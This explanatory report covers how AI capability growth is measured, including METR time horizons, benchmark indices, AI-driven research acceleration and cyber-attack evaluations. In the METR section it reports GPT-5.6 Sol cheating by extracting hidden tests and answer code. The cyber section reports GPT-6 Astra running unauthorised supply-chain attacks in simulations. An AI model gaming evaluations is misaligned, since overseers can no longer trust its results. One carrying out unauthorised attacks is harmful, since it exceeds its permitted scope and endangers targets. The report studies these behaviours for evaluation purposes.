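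| Model | Released | January 2026, before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9 min) | about 4 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | — | about 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h (32 min–1 h 46 min) | — |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min) | — |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min–8 h) | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min) | — |
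| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | — | about 12 h (5.3–66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | — | at least 16 h; no reliable figure |

The rounded figures in the last column for models up to GPT-5 come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The growth over the whole period is far larger than the uncertainty. In the January figures, the low end of the interval for Opus 4.5 is about 25 times the high end for GPT-4. Comparisons between neighbouring models are much less certain. The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, for example, mostly overlap.

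The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In January the suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them.

When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks can measure the 80% horizon for longer as models improve. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of such trends, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours.

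According to METR (2026), its next result, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capability on five separate tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

METR published a longer task suite in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described it in a post whose title says that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

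### Doubling times and their data windows

METR's January release gives three doubling times, each fitted to a different set of models.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Released since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Released since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |

The 196-day figure combines old and new estimates, because METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the larger suite. The other two figures use only new estimates. A shorter window contains fewer models, so a single strong release can change the fitted trend more.

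Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in task suite. On the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for those since 2024. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made growth look faster. Still, growth since 2024 was faster than the long-run average on both suites.

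All three doubling times predate the March correction, but cutting the latest horizons by 20% removes only about a third of a doubling, which makes little difference to a rate measured over several doublings.

Later estimates put the doubling time at around four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Doubling every four months means horizons grow eightfold in a year.

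The growth rate is also more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the estimates could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged.

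### One scale for many benchmarks

METR's tasks are mostly about software, so faster growth there could reflect developers' concentration on coding. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked with a broader set of tests. They estimated a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark, using the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

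A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point.

The next table applies the formula to three invented benchmarks with a slope of 4, using the paper's capability estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Benchmark difficulty | GPT-4 (C = 1.60) | GPT-5 (C = 2.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | almost 100% |
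| 2.1 | 11.9% | 90.0% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 0.4% |

The gap in capability is the same in every row, but it shows up only on the middle benchmark. Ho and colleagues therefore link benchmarks through the models they have in common. If one model was tested on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the medium benchmark connects them all. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They set the zero point, which is arbitrary, at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning.

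The capability of the best models at each date rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so the method does not force a steady rise.

A single number doesn't show differences in what models are good at. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The scores also reflect the faults of the benchmarks, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Still, the capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, so models that rate higher on one measure generally rate higher on the other.

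Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of growth had changed. The best fit was two straight lines meeting in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 after it, 1.95 times as fast. When they ran the same procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. The finding is weak on its own, but METR's time horizons also suggest faster growth from about 2024. The two results are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models.

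The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) applies this method to a growing set of results, on a scale with larger numbers. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and later updates, gives these scores for the best-known models:

- GPT-4, March 2023: 125.8
- o1, December 2024: 142.3
- GPT-5, August 2025: 150
- GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 167

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025. Its later estimate, covering September 2024 to September 2026, is 14 points a year. Scores rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. By this measure, growth sped up in 2024 and then continued at a nearly constant rate.

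The index also gives a rough check on METR's doubling time. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Fourteen or fifteen points a year would then mean nearly three doublings, or about one every four months. This only checks for consistency, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

### Uneven steps between named generations

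The estimates from Ho and colleagues show how much the capability gain varies from one product to the next, even when the annual rate is steady. The last column converts each gain into the time it would take at the average rate of 0.55 units a year.

| Step | Gain in capability | Equivalent time on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 1.05 | 23 months |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 0.56 | 12 months |
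| o3 to GPT-5 | 0.14 | 3 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June to October 2024 | 0.16 | 3 to 4 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 | 0.04 | under 1 month |

On these figures, Anthropic improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet more in an update that kept the same name than it improved its models from version 3.7 to version 4. The comparison between 3.7 and 4 puts Opus 4 at a slight disadvantage, because it was allowed less written reasoning in the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

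The table also helps to explain the muted reaction to GPT-5. GPT-5 was a large advance over GPT-4, but people already using o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, saw only a small one. Frequent intermediate releases make each new generation look less dramatic, whatever the underlying rate of progress.

METR's central estimate of the time horizon more than doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, although the models came out only two and a half months apart and the change in version number was minor. The estimate for Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours, so some of that jump may be noise.

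### How quickly hard tests fill up

Models now saturate new benchmarks within a year or two, and sometimes within months. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) lists some of the gains during 2025. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. The best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take mathematicians hours or days, rose from about 10% to 25%.

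Scores on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, rose even faster. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

These two scores come from different problem sets, since the launch version had 50 problems and the corrected version that Epoch AI published in June 2026 had 43. The correction was part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but they can't explain most of the rise. If errors had made 42% of Tier 4 unsolvable, a model that solved everything else would still have scored 58%.

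Ho and colleagues warned in 2025 that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks were probably too high. When every model scores near zero, the data contain little information about how far they are from succeeding.

Rapid saturation is a poor measure of the speed of progress. Designers make new benchmarks slightly too hard for current models, so a moderate gain in capability can move scores across most of the scale. In the example with three invented benchmarks, the same advance adds 78 percentage points to one score and less than half a point to each of the others. Saturation shows that models have passed a certain level of difficulty. To measure how fast they are improving, researchers need to put tests of different difficulty on a common scale, as the ECI does.

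### Whether progress sped up again after 2025

Growth on the public index looks steady through 2026, but the index includes only models that outsiders can test. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that capability there was growing very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the research.

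Anthropic's internal version of the capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

Outsiders can't check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's faster growth came from catching up with competitors, and cites economists who attribute much of it to increased spending. The estimate is a serious reason to suspect a new acceleration at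 one company, but it is weaker evidence than the public record that supports the 2024 speed-up.

Records of actual work also show growth, from a lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete real research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

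Models on METR's chart had passed a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks in 2025, so their performance on real work at OpenAI lags well behind their performance on the test suite. One reason may be that companies can readily train models on work that a computer can mark, but find it harder when success depends on judgement. In November, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in the November tests.

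### A forecast from 2024, checked against 2025

The measurements strongly support the claim that capability has grown from model to model, at least for tasks with checkable answers. One way to judge whether growth will continue at the same rate is to test how well the same method would have predicted past growth. Ho and colleagues did this by fitting a straight line to the best models available at the start of September 2024 and extending it over the following year.

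The line slightly underestimated the progress that followed, probably because, just after the cut-off, developers began to release models that reason before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues chose this cut-off as a hard case, since a line fitted to older models contains no information about a new training method.

The error was modest, which supports using simple extrapolation over a year or so. But this was a single test over one year, in which the surprise happened to be an improvement. A shortage of computing power would have caused an error in the other direction, and extrapolation would not have predicted that either.

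## How far the measured trend can be extended

METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The table projects that figure two years ahead at each of the three doubling times METR published in January 2026, counting 167 hours as a working month.

| Doubling time | Models included | Doublings in two years | Horizon in February 2028 | Horizon reaches one month |
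|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | 3.7 | about 160 hours (1 month) | early 2028 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 5.6 | about 570 hours (3.4 months) | mid-2027 |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 8.2 | about 3,500 hours (21 months) | early 2027 |

The rows are illustrations, not forecasts. They share a starting point and a method, so the choice of data window alone makes the last result 22 times the first. An error in the starting point would matter less. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Starting from that figure would delay each row by about three-quarters of a doubling time, or two to five months.

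METR (2026) is a January note on the limits of METR's original paper, written by one of its main authors. He stands by the long-run slope and by the paper's extrapolation to a one-month horizon in 2030, which even the slowest row now reaches two years early. But he calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration.

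### An S-curve through the same points

All three rows assume that growth stays exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that METR's data support a levelling-off about as well as they support exponential growth. It fitted an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve in its original paper, but that curve's turning point was far in the future.

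The fitting method matters a great deal. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and his co-authors minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the last few models largely determine their curve. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds about 190 to the total error, while missing GPT-4's four minutes by 100% adds only 16.

The S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They concede that the comparison isn't fair, because METR's curve was never fitted to minimise that kind of error. They also judged each curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

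Later models provide a better test. An S-curve of this type reaches exactly half its ceiling at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. METR's larger task suite gives GPT-5 about three hours, which would raise the ceiling to about six. METR then estimated horizons of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so that result alone doesn't rule out a six-hour ceiling, but the Mythos Preview result showed by spring 2026 that the simple S-curve forecast had failed.

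The paper's second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats an AI system's horizon as the product of the underlying language model's ability and the boost from training it to reason before answering. Each follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove, for an idealised version, that the product keeps growing rapidly until the last component passes its turning point, and then levels off. Fitted to the data, the model places the turning point for underlying ability in November 2024 and projects the one for reasoning in June 2026.

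This version stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and only then predicted a plateau. METR's November update and the Epoch Capabilities Index have since shown continued growth, which is evidence against a plateau. Both this forecast and METR's exponential were too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's three-hour time horizon gives less than seven hours by April 2026, under half of METR's minimum for Mythos Preview.

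Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and offer their model as an alternative, not a rebuttal. Their best argument still holds even though the curve failed. A smooth trend may consist of several separate advances that each level off. If so, the trend continues only while new advances arrive, and the fit can't be used to predict whether the next one will.

### Running out of tasks

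No task in the METR suite used for these estimates takes a person more than 30 hours. Every horizon projected for 2028 in the table above is at least five times that long, so no model could demonstrate such a horizon on this suite.

The estimates become unreliable well below the length of the longest task. *How to game the METR plot*, by the forum user shash42, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the best models' horizons in 2025. Human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated length most for the tasks it lists as longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to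 60%.

The formula can give odd results at the edge of the data. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

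In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured result depends on how METR (2026) counts those attempts.

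| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The top and bottom rows differ by about four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of growth at 131 days per doubling. Counting cheated attempts as failures may understate ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

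METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capability to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. That is a reasonable way to assess one model, but because the assessment relies partly on the trend, it can't also count as independent evidence that the trend continued.

### Whether ten times longer always means the same advance

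METR's formula assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it, and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time.

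The curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks in that stretch are about equally hard for AI, however long they take a person. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases look the same size on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their method by predicting results on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. It did better than METR's approach on all 12 accuracy measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same results, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

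Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without using the time humans take on tasks. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are inexact.

Extrapolation depends on those labels staying accurate. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should continue the straight line. If the curve flattens again between a week and three months, a small gain in ability would carry the horizon across that range within one or two releases. If the curve steepens instead, the horizon would hardly move even as the models improved. Their analysis assumes that METR's tasks represent real software work and that the human times are sound, so it doesn't address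 objections to those assumptions.

### What the public record can support

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of why the public data couldn't support such a forecast. Its data cover 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to 12 August 2026.

Costa wanted to relate training compute to time horizons, but only seven of the 62 systems had both figures. METR had not measured any of the 35 systems that anyone can download. Developers had published too little to estimate compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all the closed 2026 systems in the sample, so the missing cases are mostly the models that a forecast is about.

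The audit also compared the seven systems that METR had measured on both its original and its enlarged suite. On a logarithmic scale, the gaps between models were about 1.2 times as wide on the new suite (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). This difference alone shortens a measured doubling time by about a sixth. On the old suite, METR's doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days, and dividing by 1.2 gives about 90, close to the 89 days in the table. The two calculations share much of their data, so they were likely to agree. With a doubling time of 109 days instead of 89, the fastest row would give about 1,250 hours instead of 3,500.

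METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record. Those 52 share tasks, methods and possible errors, so they aren't independent confirmations of a trend. METR's share reflects Costa's selection as much as the field, because he chose systems for an analysis that needed METR's horizons. The sample is incomplete and contains no private data, and the comparison of suites treats the old scores as error-free. Costa doesn't rule out forecasting, but he asks forecasters to state which version of a test they are extending, how they linked it to earlier versions, and how well the same method would have predicted past results.

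### Half the attempts, on one kind of work

If AI reaches a one-month horizon as projected, it would still fail at half of its attempts at month-long projects, so companies might still be unable to hand such projects to it. According to METR, some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where failure has serious consequences and mistakes are hard to spot.

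Trying again helps less than a 50% chance of success suggests. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. METR's curves would imply about 60% if the attempts were independent. So a model that fails a task once will usually fail it on the next attempt too.

Nobody can currently measure the 99% horizon. METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

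Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. At a doubling time of 131 days, closing that gap would take about two years or a little more. That would be a modest delay, but it rests on the separate assumption that screen work improves as fast as software.

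Another reason to expect tests to overstate models' real performance is that developers can train a model on almost any task that a computer can mark. To avoid this in an automatically marked test, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the ones developers train on, which it says is hard.

Agents' performance on real work also lags behind their performance on tests, and Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google records that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. OpenAI's published success rates show faster growth at lower levels of reliability. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so at success rates well below 50%, the length of task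 had more than doubled in seven months. Both comparisons are uncertain because staff may have given the agents different kinds of work in the two periods. Together they suggest that agents sometimes manage much longer tasks than before, while the length of task they can complete reliably is growing slowly.

### "1000 times as capable"

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) argues that an economy organised around growth makes advanced AI more dangerous. To show how quickly AI is advancing, the paper extends METR's 80% time horizons at a doubling time of seven months. It concludes that AI systems will be "over 1000 times as capable as they are today" within six years, and roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030.

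The arithmetic is correct, since six years contain just over ten doublings and ten doublings multiply task length by 1,024. But someone who can run a two-year project of 4,000 working hours isn't 1,000 times as capable as a colleague who can be trusted only with four-hour jobs. The first person may just be better at planning, or at noticing mistakes before they spread.

Horizons are also inconsistent when read as amounts of capability. The same model would be 40 to 100 times less capable at using a screen than at writing software. And the tenfold step from three minutes to 30 would have to equal the tenfold step from 30 minutes to five hours, but Nguyen and Fithian found the second step much harder.

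O'Neill and colleagues add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. Their economic argument depends only on rapid improvement, not on the figure. The figure also can't support a claim about danger, because a model that handles tasks 1,000 times as long doesn't necessarily do 1,000 times as much harm.

### What could slow growth

If compute for the largest training runs keeps growing about fivefold a year, those runs will use about 25 times as much compute in two years. A three-month run would have to last about six years to use that much compute on the same chips, so nearly all of the increase has to come from more or better chips, which take money to buy and power to run. A serious shortage of chips, money or power would slow the growth in compute.

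It is much less clear how much a shortage of chips would slow capability growth. Estimating this would require knowing how compute relates to horizons, and Costa's record gives both figures for only seven systems. A shortage would slow progress, but developers could partly compensate with better methods, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5.

A lack of suitable training data may be a tighter limit for some skills. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If this is the main constraint, capabilities could keep growing in software while those in other work fall further behind.

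The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown for a related reason. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers could increase reinforcement learning compute much faster than total compute while it was a tiny share of the total, but they can't do so once the share is large. The Epoch index rose steadily through September 2026 and shows no sign of a slowdown yet, though the predicted window runs to the end of 2027.

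### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest evidence that growth could speed up is METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of it to the use of AI but considers that share very uncertain.

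The size of the speed-up depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across METR's alternative methods, and only 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. One explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. thezvi notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document published with Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in the one for a later model. METR's estimate of about 2 times is higher partly because it includes unreleased models.

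ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the company's redactions by arguing that publishing the causes would show others how to go faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

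Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since staff gave quick answers in informal polls and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. The overall gain could be much smaller even if the employees were right. If AI made half of the research work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time at all, the whole would go only twice as fast.

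Further acceleration would then depend on AI taking over the slower half. Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers use their models mainly as assistants, with signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. In METR's November tests, models were still poor at designing useful evaluations, which takes the kind of judgement that research also needs. The most important open question about the pace of growth is probably whether models will learn this judgement as quickly as they learned to code.

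Small changes in pace have large effects if they accumulate. The next table starts from 12 hours and a first doubling that takes 131 days. Each later doubling takes slightly more or less time than the one before.

| Each doubling takes | Second doubling | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 144 days | about 300 hours |
| The same time | 131 days | about 570 hours |
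| 10% less than the last | 118 days | about 2,550 hours |

By the second doubling, the three cases are 13 days apart, a gap far too small to detect in METR's data. But after two years, the horizon in the last case is more than eight times that in the first. METR describes the same sensitivity in a model by AI Futures, a forecasting group. Changing one assumption about how quickly doublings shorten moves the model's forecast date for the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

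METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. People could also decide to slow growth, and a curve fitted to past releases can't predict whether they will. According to The Indian Express, Dario Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry in September 2026, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI but not from Nvidia's Jensen Huang or President Trump.

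## Tests of dangerous capabilities in successive models

Growth in general ability is not enough to show that a new model is more dangerous. Testers therefore measure harmful skills directly, such as breaking into networks, helping people make viruses or changing voters' minds. They learn most when they give the same test to two generations of models. Such comparisons are common for computer attacks but rare for biology and persuasion.

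### Turning browser flaws into working attacks

An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do what an attacker wants. In early 2026, Anthropic's best public model was good at finding flaws but not at writing exploits for them. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. But when Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found into exploits, the model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

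A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, described the same experiment with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran 250 attempts, five from each of 50 known crashes. The new model wrote working exploits in 181 of them and got most of the way to one in another 29, so the success rate rose from under 1% to 72%.

The two sets of attempts weren't identical, because Anthropic had not yet made the experiment a standard test when Opus 4.6 attempted it. But the differences in set-up could hardly explain such a large gap.

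Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successful runs picked out the same two flaws as the most promising, so the model did not find 181 separate ways into Firefox. Mozilla had also fixed all the flaws in the next version of the browser. The test left out the browser's *sandbox*, a barrier that confines a malicious web page, and its other defences, which a real attacker would also need to get past. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview once got past such defences by combining four flaws in a browser, but one case isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

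In its other comparison, Anthropic gave each model one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning full control of the program. Opus 4.6 and its smaller sibling, Sonnet 4.6, each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at levels 1 and 2, one at level 3 and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5. Complete takeovers increased much more sharply than mild crashes, which is the pattern to expect when a takeover requires a long chain of steps, as in the 20-step example.

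Anthropic attributes the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, in this case a harmful skill resulted from general improvement.

Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's wider claims about Mythos Preview. Security professionals hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the same sudden improvement in AI-written bug reports that the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman had noticed. Mozilla fixed an unprecedented number of hidden flaws with help from Mythos Preview and other models. Because several models contributed, this is better evidence of a rapid trend than of a jump at one release.

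Carlini and colleagues also say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This suggests the model could greatly help people who are not security experts, but it is an anecdote with no comparison group. Cost would not stop many attackers either, since a thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost Anthropic under $20,000 in total.

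### An attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which a model can practise an attack from beginning to end. One of them simulates a company network. Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results for the first version of that model and for Opus 4.6. The other two results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published soon afterwards.

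| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | — | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | — | 6 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this attack. The later version also completed a second range, built around industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed to complete that range.

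Ten attempts per model are too few to detect small differences. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, the later version would still have six or more of the nine by chance nearly one time in five. The difference between Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview is more convincing because the average number of steps also rose.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a defended network. The model starts with network access, which a real intruder would have to gain first. Nobody is watching for intruders, much of the usual defensive software is missing, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests so far show a clear gain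 in attacking skill, but not how much that gain would help against a competent defence. AISI plans to add active monitoring and live responses to its ranges.

A model's unprompted behaviour can also change between generations. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the target relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra may be no more inclined to attack than its predecessor, since a more skilled model also completes more of the attacks it starts, but the result for the target would be the same.

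### The pace of growth in cyber skills

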